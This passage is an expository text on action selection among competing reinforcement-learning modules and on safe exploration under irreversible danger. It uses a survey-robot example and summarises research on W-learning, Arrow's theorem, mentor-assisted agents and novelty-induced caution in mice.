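Some other designs average each module's best action. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) say in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this leads to oscillation and poor policies. If a tree stands straight ahead, one module's best action may be to steer left and another's to steer right, and averaging them sends the agent into the tree. If the modules instead score every direction, both can give a low score to going straight ahead.

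Rosenblatt and Payton let a unit combine its inputs by any formula, but their examples covered only parts of a robot's control. Tyrrell therefore had to extend their ideas to control a complete animal, and the extended version performed best of the methods tested in Tyrrell's simulated world, as Bryson notes in *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*.

A plain sum fails when the inputs are not separate benefits. For example, adding need and opportunity gives a full animal next to food a strong drive to eat. To avoid this problem, Tyrrell used need + need × opportunity for water.

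Several opportunities to meet the same need cause a similar problem. If there are three poor patches of food in the south, each with a score of 0.3, their sum of 0.9 exceeds the score of the good patch in the west, although the animal can feed at only one patch at a time. It would be better to count the best patch in each direction in full and the others at, say, a tenth, since spare patches help only if the best one is empty. The south then scores 0.36. Adding the scores for food and water in the east is still correct, because the animal gets both.

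### Who loses most by being overruled

Designers usually tune such formulas by hand until the agent behaves well. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that the numbers could instead be a by-product of learning. A value-based learning module already estimates each action's eventual reward, and this estimate is called the action's *Q-value*. A program with one goal uses Q-values only to find its best action. But Humphrys notes in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that they also show how much the module would lose if the agent did something else, and therefore where it can compromise.

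Write Qᵢ(a) for module i's estimate for action a in the present situation, and aᵢ for the action it rates highest. Its loss when the agent takes action a is

Lᵢ(a) = Qᵢ(aᵢ) − Qᵢ(a)

Humphrys compares several ways of using these numbers, including:

- *W-learning*: each module that is not in control learns a number Wᵢ, its average loss under the module that is. The module with the highest W takes control.
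- Largest total: the agent takes the action with the highest Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + … .
- Smallest worst loss: the agent takes the action for which the largest of the losses L₁(a), L₂(a), … is as small as possible.

Suppose the survey robot has an exploration module that scores each route by its number of new cells, and a danger module that scores the same route as −1,200 × danger.

| Route | Exploration score | Danger score | Total | Exploration's loss | Danger's loss | Larger loss |
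|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Detour | 4 | −1.2 | **2.8** | 6 | 1.2 | **6** |
| Scrub | 5 | −7.2 | −2.2 | 5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Edge | 7 | −12 | −5 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Crossing | 10 | −60 | −50 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The robot takes Detour if it picks the action with the largest total or the one with the smallest worst loss. W-learning chooses only between the modules' favourite actions, Crossing and Stay. The danger module would lose 60 if the robot took Crossing, and the exploration module would lose 10 if the robot took Stay, so the danger module wins and the robot stays at its base.

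W-learning reaches this result through a series of takeovers. Suppose the danger module starts in control. The exploration module learns that it loses 10 points when the robot stays at the base. The danger module has no recorded loss yet, so the exploration module takes over and sends the robot along Crossing. The danger module's W then climbs towards 60, and once it passes 10, the exploration module cannot regain control.

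Humphrys explains in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that the modules do not share actions, so each can learn how bad another module's choice is only by experiencing it. Letting every module experience every other one in control is impractical, so W-learning only approximates the smallest worst loss. Trying the alternatives also suits a simulation better than a real robot, which may not survive Crossing.

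A simpler method gives control to the module with the highest score. Humphrys calls it "Maximize the Best Happiness" and observes that, unlike W-learning, it does not take into account how a module would fare under the other modules' actions. For the survey robot, the method selects Crossing, because the exploration module's best score is 10 and the danger module's is 0. If the designers add 20 points to the danger module's score for every route, the method selects Stay, even though the module's preferences have not changed. The bonus does not affect the other methods, because they depend only on differences between a module's scores.

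Humphrys expected minimising the worst loss to work better than choosing the action with the highest single score or the largest total. One argument against using totals is that many small gains can outweigh one severe loss. If an action gains 20 modules one point each but loses another module 15, an agent that maximises the total will take it, even if the losing module is the one that keeps the agent fed.

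Choosing the option with the smallest worst loss has the opposite weakness, because it considers only the module that loses most. If the danger score is −600 × danger, this method selects Scrub, where the larger loss is 5. Scrub's total is 1.4, compared with 3.4 for Detour. If 600 cells is the right value for the robot, this choice gives up 2 cells' worth of value on every trip to keep the losses more even. That may be sensible when the modules represent different people, but there is no need to treat the survey robot's modules equally.

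The estimates can also be misleading because Q-learning, the usual learning method, calculates each module's estimates as if that module will choose all later actions too. The exploration module's value for survival would therefore be based on the robot taking Crossing on every future trip, even if the danger module will actually keep it on Detour. Simpkins and Isbell call for modules that learn from what the agent really does next, at least when the agent adds up their estimates. The total then leads to the best overall policy, as long as the modules measure reward on comparable scales.

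### Modules have no common unit

The last condition is a demanding one. Suppose another programmer writes the danger module and scores each route as −100 × danger. The module still ranks the routes in the same order, and a robot with no other module would still stay at its base, so testing the module alone would reveal no change. Combined with the exploration module, however, it leads to different choices under all three methods:

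| Danger score | W-learning | Largest total | Smallest worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,200 × danger | Stay | Detour | Detour |
| −100 × danger | Crossing | Edge | Edge |

The danger module now loses only 5 points if the robot takes Crossing, so the exploration module wins under W-learning. Edge has the highest total, 7 − 1 = 6, compared with 5 for Crossing and 3.9 for Detour. Edge also has the smallest maximum loss to any one module, 3 points.

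Learning the numbers therefore saves designers only some of the work. The numbers measure how much a module prefers one action to another, but each module has its own units, so a loss of 5 in one is not necessarily less important than a loss of 10 in another. Designers who train two modules separately still have to decide how to convert between their units.

An obvious remedy is to rescale each module's scores so that its best available action gets 1 and its worst gets 0. For the five original routes, a range of 10 cells now counts the same as a range of 0.05 in danger, so losing the robot counts as much as 200 cells. The robot takes Edge, whatever units the programmers used.

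But suppose the robot discovers a sixth route that it should never take, with 1 new cell and a danger of 0.5. The range of danger becomes ten times as wide, so the implied weight on danger falls to 20 cells. The robot then switches to Crossing and accepts five times as much danger as before.

### The impossibility argument

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no cleverer formula can solve this problem in general. They treated the modules as voters and applied a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Simpkins and Isbell restate the argument with five conditions that an ideal arbitrator should meet:

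- Universality: it works for any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether action A ranks above action B doesn't depend on what other actions are available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's scores by a positive number doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module always gets its way.

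If there are three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five.

Suppose a module scores two actions, A and B, at 3 and 7. Changing the module's unit and zero point can turn these scores into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000. If such changes must not affect the choice and no third action may serve as a reference, the arbitrator can use only the fact that B scores higher than A. It therefore has to work from rankings of pairs, as in an election.

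Majority voting between pairs of actions can leave no winner. Suppose one module ranks three actions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two modules rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so each action loses to another. Arrow proved that every other rule that works from such rankings also breaks at least one of the conditions.

Each method for the survey robot fails at least one condition. The results of totals, W-learning and the smallest worst loss depend on the units. Rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 makes the choice depend on irrelevant routes. A strict ranking such as "least danger first" meets every condition except the last, because the danger module's preference always prevails.

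The argument above has a gap if the zero points have a real meaning. It lets them move, whereas scale invariance, as Simpkins and Isbell define it, covers only changes of unit. If each module has a natural zero and no negative scores, an agent can multiply the scores instead of adding them. Changing a module's unit then multiplies every action's total by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The survey robot could multiply new cells by the chance of survival. Crossing would win with 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, and it would still win if the programmers wrote the chance as 95 per cent instead of 0.95.

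Using that product avoids the problem of units, but the trade-off it sets between the goals isn't always sensible. It suits a robot that must carry its data home, but not one that transmits data as it goes and still has a thousand trips ahead.

The theorem also concerns a single arbitrator that must work for every possible set of modules. Designers who know which two modules they are combining can choose the units themselves, as they would choose the weights in a sum. The theorem matters most to programmers who hope to combine modules from different projects without changing them.

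### An arbitrator with its own standard

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship and adding a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides for the good of the whole agent. They did not specify how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell supplied a method for this, *Arbi-Q*, in which the arbitrator is a program that learns which module to put in control. The agent takes that module's best action, and the arbitrator receives a reward that its designers define for the agent as a whole.

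They tested it on the rabbit. The food module received 1 point for eating and lost 0.1 on all other steps. The wolf module lost 1 point when the wolf caught the rabbit and received 0.1 on all other steps. The arbitrator received 1 point when the rabbit ate, nothing when the wolf caught it, and 0.5 on all other steps. After being caught, the rabbit reappeared elsewhere and continued.

When the modules' rewards were comparable, Arbi-Q ended up scoring about the same as a program that added the modules' estimates. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the adding program settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. Arbi-Q learned to give control to the wolf module when the wolf was close and to the food module otherwise.

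Arbi-Q's robustness follows almost directly from its design, because the arbitrator uses only each module's best action, which doesn't change when the module's rewards are multiplied by 10. The comparison also favours Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator learned from the score that the researchers used to judge both programs, while the adding program never received that score. Without the change of scale, Arbi-Q gained little from this advantage.

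The arbitrator can also require a lot of training. If it has to consider the positions of the rabbit, the food and the wolf together, it must again handle all 15,625 combinations. But it chooses between two modules instead of four moves, so it has 31,250 values to learn instead of 62,500.

Putting one module in control at a time also rules out compromise actions. With the exploration and danger modules, Arbi-Q could send the survey robot only to Crossing or Stay. Gupta and colleagues therefore have the arbitrator learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted total:

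w₁ × Q₁(a) + w₂ × Q₂(a) + …

Learned weights can correct a mismatch between units. If losing the survey robot should count as much as 200 cells of exploration, a danger module that scores the loss at −1,200 needs a weight of 1/6 when exploration has a weight of 1. If the module scores it at −100, the arbitrator can give danger a weight of 1 and exploration a weight of 1/2. In either case, the robot takes Edge.

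Gupta and colleagues tested their method on the rabbit's task, a racetrack and the video game Qbert, and found it highly robust to differences in reward scale. In Qbert, it played about as well as a standard single learner and needed less practice. The method can also use modules already trained in another project.

Both methods need an overall reward, so designers still have to decide how bad it is to lose the robot compared with leaving ground unmapped. In the rabbit's task, the arbitrator's reward makes being caught only half a point worse than an uneventful step, because the rabbit comes back. The same reward would produce reckless behavior in an animal that could not come back.

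### Several bodily needs and unprompted exploration

Separate modules may also have an advantage while an agent is learning. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a single learner with a team of modules in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent started in the centre and could sense resources only in the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step unless the agent found more of that resource. The resources never ran out, but if the agent stayed in one corner, its other three levels would fall.

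The single learner earned reward for reducing an overall measure of its distance from the four targets. The modular agent had four learners, each of which earned reward for bringing one level closer to its target. All four received the same information as the single learner. The agent added up their estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and ran continuously for 30,000 steps.

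Learning programs usually start by acting at random, so that they don't settle too early on the first thing that works. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1% over periods ranging from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer period, while the modular agent did about equally well with any of them. Even when its random actions dropped to 1% after one step, the modular agent kept its levels at least as close to their targets as the best single learners did.

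Dulberg and colleagues suggest that competition between modules produced the exploration. Suppose the agent finds water and stays there. Its water level stays high, but its food level keeps falling, and eventually the food module's scores outweigh the water module's and move the agent elsewhere. The water module would not have sent the agent to the new place, but it still learns what is there. An action that serves one module's known need is therefore exploration for the other three.

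The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and their comparison can't fully isolate it, because the two agents also used different reward formulas. Each module's reward was the fall in the square of its own shortfall, while the single learner's was the fall in

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is one level's distance from its target. This formula gives extra weight to the largest shortfall, unlike a plain sum of the four modules' squares. Some of the difference in behaviour may come from that.

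In another test, halfway through the agent's life, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agent had met before. On average over 50 runs, the single learner then did worse at controlling the other three levels and did not clearly recover. The modular agent controlled them about as well as before. The module for the fixed level no longer earned any reward, but the other three modules still had clear rewards of their own.

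Dulberg and colleagues extended the work to a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without an added incentive, coped better with changing environments, and continued to control their levels well as the number of needs grew. The researchers attributed the agents' robustness partly to this exploration and partly to the separate modules' more efficient representation of what they had learned.

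The 2022 design avoided the problem of units because all four needs had the same target, rate of decline and reward formula. It was therefore reasonable to add the modules' estimates, whereas it would not be reasonable to add map cells to accidents. Nothing in that grid could destroy the agent, so a module could safely lead it into unfamiliar places. If a survey robot's charging module led it across unmapped ground in the same way, the robot might be destroyed before its exploration module could learn anything from the trip.

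## Exploring when the danger is not known in advance

So far the survey robot has been given the danger of every route. Without that information it has to learn from experience, which is less useful for learning about fatal danger than about a route's other drawbacks. If the robot maps few cells on one route, it can take another next time. Driving off a cliff would also show that a route was a bad choice, but the fall would destroy the robot before it could use that information.

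The agent's observations are weak evidence of how dangerous a route is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. On Edge, fifty trips in a row are safe about 60% of the time, so a run that long doesn't show that a route has no danger.

### A route that may be deadly

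Suppose the robot finds a new route with 12 cells at the start of its 1,000-trip mission. The danger is either 0.001, the same as on Detour, or 0.2, and the robot can't tell which from its base. These are the expected totals if it takes the same route every time:

| Route | Cells if the new route is safe (0.001) | Cells if it is deadly (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the new route | 7,588 | 60 |
| Always Detour | 2,529 | 2,529 |

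If p is the chance that the new route is safe, committing to it is better when 7,588p + 60(1 − p) is more than 2,529, which means p must be above about 33%.

Another new route is as dangerous as Detour but might be useless. It reveals either 12 cells per trip or none. If the robot tries it once and finds nothing, it loses 4 cells and can go back to Detour. If the route is good, the robot gains about 5,058 cells over the mission. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.08%, a threshold about 400 times lower than for the deadly route.

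With the deadly route, a robot that makes the first trip will never have reason to return to Detour, because each trip it survives multiplies the odds that the route is safe by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. If it starts at a 33% chance of safety, it is at 38% after one trip, 82% after ten and 98% after twenty. The robot therefore only has to decide whether to make the first trip. Waiting doesn't help, because it learns nothing about the new route from trips along Detour and has less time left to benefit from it. With only 20 trips left, the new route would yield about 238 cells if safe and 59 if deadly. The known routes would yield up to 140, because the robot would then take Edge and Crossing instead of Detour, so it would need a 45% chance of safety to commit to the new route.

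A robot that averaged the two possible dangers would be far too cautious. At p = 33% the average is 0.13. If every trip had a danger of 0.13, the route would yield only about 90 cells before an accident, and the robot should refuse it. A robot using the average would keep refusing until p reached 98%. A limit of 0.01 on the danger of each trip would keep it away until p was above 95%. Both rules treat the trips as separate gambles, but the trips all depend on the same unknown fact, so if the first few are safe, the rest probably are too.

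Still, a robot that commits at 33% has a two-in-three chance of being on the deadly route, where it lasts five trips on average. Owners who send many robots to different sites can accept that risk, but someone with only one robot may reasonably want better odds.

### What a warning is worth

A robot can accept a lower chance that a route is safe if it gets warnings it can survive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell mention that an agent may sometimes detect close calls. Suppose that each trip on a deadly route has a 20% chance of destroying the robot and a 40% chance of causing a skid from which it recovers, while a safe route never causes skids. The robot can try an unknown route and leave for good at the first skid. If the route is deadly, the robot escapes two times in three. It therefore needs only a 14% chance that the route is safe, instead of 33%, for the first trip to be worthwhile.

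A warning the robot can see from a distance is better still. Suppose the robot can look for loose rock on the new route from a ridge. It sees loose rock 90% of the time if the route is deadly and 10% of the time if it is safe. Before looking, it puts the chance that the route is safe at 30%, so it would take Detour and map 2,529 cells.

If the agent sees no loose rock, which happens 34% of the time, the chance that the new route is safe rises to 79% and it takes that route. Otherwise the chance falls to 5% and it stays with Detour. Looking first raises its expected total to 3,722 cells, a gain of about 1,190, which is nearly half of what it would have mapped on Detour. A perfect sign would add about 1,520. Spending a whole trip on the look loses only 4 cells of mapping. Even if reaching the ridge carried a danger of 0.05, as high as Crossing's, the gain would shrink by only about 190 cells.

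The same look doesn't help the robot when it can't change the choice. Whatever it sees, the robot takes Detour if the chance of safety was below 5% before it looked, and the new route if that chance was above 81%.

### Agents that must try everything

Designers of learning programs often want a guarantee that their programs will eventually behave as well as possible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a program with a broad guarantee of this kind will meet with disaster in dangerous surroundings.

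In their setting, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after every action. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including worlds with traps and worlds whose rules change. The *value* of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. It is scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero.

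Cohen and colleagues make one assumption about the agent's actual environment for this theorem, which is that no course of action there leads to a value approaching 1. They call this "No Heaven". An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could, within a fixed number of steps, cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The theorem is that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Such an agent is therefore either destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself.

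Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with many abilities in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. Their example is mental hospitals, which recognise that even a pen gives a person this ability. A chess program, however, loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose the survey robot passes a river every day, and driving in has a 10% chance of destroying it. It has driven in three times and never will again. There is another possible world that has matched this one exactly so far, but in which a fourth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart without making the attempt. If it is in the second world and never drives in again, it will always fall short of the best value, which breaks the guarantee. The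 same argument applies after any number of attempts, so a robot that meets the guarantee has to keep driving into the river. Its chance of surviving 50 attempts is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and over endless attempts the chance falls to zero.

The "No Heaven" assumption matters because a robot already getting almost the maximum reward forever would have nothing better to look for. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because they have to keep experimenting only in situations that make up a lasting share of their time. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known to them try everything whether or not a heaven exists.

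The theorem sets no limit on when the disaster happens, so it may come long after any real mission has ended. The theorem also applies only to agents that meet the guarantee in every computable world, however far-fetched. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether they could fly if they jumped from high enough. They never tested it, but were bothered by the thought of what they might be missing. An agent can leave such possibilities untested, as most people do.

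An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability may therefore stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts giving rewards. The second action is worth trying at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to about 1%. Another attempt isn't worth giving up 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the rewards start at step 5,000, the agent never gets them and so fails the guarantee, even though its decision was sensible given what it knew.

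### A standard that counts a trap as success

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best that any agent could do from its *current* position. A robot with broken wheels at the bottom of a ravine meets this standard, because no agent could do better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to the standard in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. If it ends up in Hell, all its actions are equally bad from then on, so the standard counts it as a success.

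The standard is therefore too lenient, because an agent can meet it after any disaster, and also too demanding, because the agent must keep testing absurd possibilities. A better standard would compare the agent with a policy that started from the same place. But "Heaven or Hell" shows that no agent can do well by that standard in every world without further help.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the possible solutions into three kinds. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, tell it about the dangers beforehand, or let it ask someone. Most work on learning agents makes the first assumption, often by returning the agent to the start after each attempt. The assumption is reasonable for a game but not for a robot that has to survive its first attempt.

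### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues chose the third way. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects that watching the mentor will change its beliefs a lot, both about the world and about the mentor's habits.

They proved that the chance of Mentee handing control to the mentor shrinks to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a limited amount of uncertainty. If it kept handing over control at a steady rate, it would have to keep learning at a steady rate, and it would run out of things to learn. The second holds because Mentee learns to predict accurately the results of following the mentor. If its own choices kept doing worse than that, it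 would detect this and change them.

Neither result guarantees safety. Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly believes a deadly action is good. The mentor also has to be trustworthy, though not necessarily skilled. A mentor who only vetoed dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the mentor can recognise the danger. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

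Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with walls, squares that sometimes gave a reward of 1, and traps that gave −30 on every step after an agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee gave the mentor control on about 7% of steps. The comparison is uneven, because Mentee could draw on the mentor's knowledge of the traps and the other agents could not. But it shows that a mentor who is poor at finding rewards can still help an agent avoid traps.

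### Knowing when to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell ask how rarely an agent can consult its mentor and still be safe. A safe agent has to keep the total chance of catastrophe small. The usual goal in learning theory, an average error that shrinks to zero, is not enough, because the chances of surviving each trip multiply. If the danger of trip number t is 1/(t + 1), it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. Over 1,000 trips the average danger is only 0.65%, but the chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,001.

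The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The second is that if the mentor's policy is simple enough for a program to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can make both its total extra danger compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero as the mission gets longer.

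The agent manages this by asking in unfamiliar situations and reusing the answers in similar ones. This relies on an assumption that Plaut, Zhu and Russell call *local generalisation*. If the mentor gave advice in situation x′ and the agent follows it in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the right advice would have given by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

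where L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know. Suppose L is 0.002 per degree of slope. Advice given for a slope of 10 degrees then adds at most 0.01 to the danger on a slope of 15 degrees. The assumption fails where a tiny visible difference separates safety from disaster, such as firm snow and snow over a crevasse, unless the robot has a sensor that tells them apart.

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many situations. As before, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help shrink to zero. But the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With one measurement, halving the guaranteed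 average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps. With ten, it takes about 4 million times as many. Real agents may do much better than the bound.

Cohen and colleagues list several simpler triggers for asking. An agent can ask when a very low reward is likely, when no situation it knows resembles the present one, or when its best and worst actions have nearly equal estimates. The last trigger suits an agent that doesn't know what to do, but an agent that was confident and wrong would not set it off.

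### Worst cases and familiar ground

A survey robot out of radio contact cannot ask anyone how dangerous a new route is. One method is to plan for the worst danger that its evidence allows. Before the robot has any evidence, the worst case for the new route is 0.2, so it takes Detour even if there is a 90% chance that the new route is safe.

Evidence from elsewhere can lower the worst case. Suppose the owners first send cheap scouts along the route. They then define the worst case as the highest danger at which the observed run of safe trips would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. If the danger must be either 0.001 or 0.2, 14 safe trips are enough to rule out 0.2. If it could be anything, the robot should take the route for its whole mission only once the worst case is below about 0.0047, which requires about 636 safe trips. The method's caution therefore depends heavily on which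 dangers its designers consider possible.

Designers can also let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, as developers of self-driving cars do. The agent then learns only about the dangers its designers already knew to include.

Other methods keep the agent close to situations it knows. One allows only actions after which the agent can probably return to where it was. The survey robot could then drive down a gentle slope, but not one too steep to climb back up. Another allows only actions that probably lead to situations similar to ones the agent has already seen. Both let the robot explore gradually without a mentor.

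Such methods can leave good ground unexplored forever. If safe, rich terrain lies beyond a steep bank, the robot will never reach it, because it can't be sure of getting back up. Familiar places may also be dangerous. The robot will pass safely through a cell with a danger of 0.05 19 times out of 20, so a single successful visit is weak evidence that the cell is safe.

### Fear that depends on uncertainty

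Designers often give exploring programs a bonus for going where their estimates are uncertain. For example, *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) treats exploration as a separate goal that draws the program towards places where its estimates are least certain, and that designers can switch off at any time. Such a bonus does not distinguish an unknown place that may be dull from one that may be fatal.

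In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) instead treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Their model has two learning systems. The *instrumental* system estimates the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. The *Pavlovian* fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in each place and favours withdrawal. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how much the fear system influences the choice.

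In the flexible version, ω follows a running average of how much recent outcomes differed from the model's predictions. It is high early on, when most outcomes are surprising, and falls as the model learns. The fear system keeps a separate record of punishment, so later rewards can't cancel that record out.

The researchers tested this in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 0.1 for each painful square, and a 10% chance of moving the wrong way. Over 1,000 rounds, raising a fixed weight ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced total pain but lengthened the journeys. At 0.9, total pain was high and the journeys were long, because the program kept avoiding painful squares instead of reaching the goal, which would have ended the round. With the flexible weight, total pain was almost as low as at a fixed 0.5, and the program took far fewer steps.

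The flexible weight settled at 0.42 because the random moves never became predictable. A fixed weight of about 0.42 would therefore have been a harder comparison than 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

Two other simulations show how constant fear affects learning. In a T-shaped maze, the program could go left for a reward of 0.1, or go right for a reward of 1 after crossing a painful stretch with a total penalty of at least 0.5. Without fear, it went to each side about equally often, because the delay made the right side only slightly better. With more fear, it went right less often and so never properly learned how valuable that side was. In a maze with three routes that differed in how painful they were, more fear reduced the total pain until ω reached 0.7. Above that, the program could spend so long wandering through painless squares that it accumulated more pain from accidental moves.

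Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in 28 people. On each of 240 trials in virtual reality, the volunteers saw one of four kinds of jellyfish and had to touch it or pull their hand back. A wrong choice was likely to bring a mild electric shock. In the first half of the trials, two kinds gave a shock half the time whatever the person did. In the second half, the right choice prevented a shock 80% of the time for all four kinds. If fear depends on uncertainty, people should have pulled back too readily in the first half and less readily in the second.

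The direct measures of withdrawal showed no significant effect. Of the several models the researchers fitted to the choices, the one with flexible fear fitted best, with or without reaction times. This is modest support for flexible fear. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so anything else that changed with practice could look like fading fear. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half. They concede that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave in much the same way.

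The simulated pain and the shocks were both survivable, so the agents could learn from them. In that respect, the pain and shocks are more like the skids on the new route than the accident itself. The model's measure of uncertainty also depends on surprises the agent has already had, so after 900 uneventful trips along Detour, a survey robot with this system would have little fear left. It would be least cautious just as it reached a route it had never tried.

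### Mice and an unfamiliar object

An animal in the wild may not survive its first mistake, so it needs some estimate of danger before it has any experience. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues studied where such an estimate might come from. They gave 26 mice a harmless new object, and at first all of the mice approached it with their tails behind them.

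Nine other mice met a familiar object in an unexpected place. They were also cautious at first but soon approached with their tails exposed. Surprise alone therefore seems enough to trigger an inspection, while an unfamiliar object prolongs the caution that follows.

The researchers linked this caution to dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Mice with a larger dopamine response there spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. When the researchers destroyed the nerve cells that supply this dopamine in other mice, those mice approached with the tail exposed more often. An earlier paper, *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018), had found that mice without these cells still backed away at first from new or intense stimuli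 but did not keep avoiding them. *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to mice that faced a moving object while pursuing rewards, which they failed to get at first.

In Akiti and colleagues' model, a mouse starts with a default guess about the threat from an unfamiliar object, based on how physically striking the object is. As the mouse returns, it comes to expect this threat earlier, while still approaching, so the expected threat near the object rises. Because nothing bad happens, the guess gradually falls to zero, and the expected threat during the approach then falls too. If the expected threat crosses a threshold before it starts to fall, the mouse stays away and has no further chance to learn that the object is harmless.

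Shen and Dayan explain the same behaviour as planning under risk. Their model mouse believes that a predator may detect it near the object and that the chance of detection grows the longer it stays. It learns only from not being detected. Suppose it initially estimates a 20% chance of detection at each of the second, third and fourth steps of a visit. Its estimate for a four-step visit is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. It can learn from two-step visits that the second step is safe. That only lowers its estimate for a four-step visit to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, so it has to make longer visits to learn that they are safe.

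Brave mice in the model start with a lower and less firmly held estimate of the danger of long visits, so they soon stay longer and learn more. Timid mice start with a high estimate that changes slowly. Their curiosity about the object falls with each visit and recovers only slowly in between, so it runs out before they have made enough safe visits to overcome their caution. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. A survey robot that puts the chance of safety on the new route at 30% is in a similar position. It never tries the route, so it never learns whether the route is safe. If it is safe, the robot misses about 5,000 cells.

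In the model, timid mice keep coming back now and then because their curiosity recovers. The model also predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach with its tail exposed, and that forcing mice to stay near the object would speed up this change. The experiment was too short to test the first prediction. The model of Akiti and colleagues did not address why timid mice keep coming back.

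Shen and Dayan represented risk aversion by having the model mice plan for the average of only the worst outcomes, with more risk-averse mice considering a smaller share of outcomes. Different beliefs about the predator could reproduce the whole range of behaviour without any risk aversion, but differences in risk aversion alone could not. That somewhat favours beliefs as the explanation, though the model has many more adjustable numbers for beliefs than for risk aversion. An experiment might separate the two explanations by letting the mice learn fully how dangerous a place is, since wrong beliefs would then fade while risk aversion would remain.

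Shen and Dayan also suggest that a population may benefit from having both bold and cautious mice, because the cautious ones can learn by watching the bold ones. The bold mice would then play the same role as the survey robot's scouts.

### One quantity for information and risk

*Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, proposes that agents don't need separate goals for exploring and staying safe. According to Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, an agent favours the actions with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is the sum of two terms:

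risk + ambiguity

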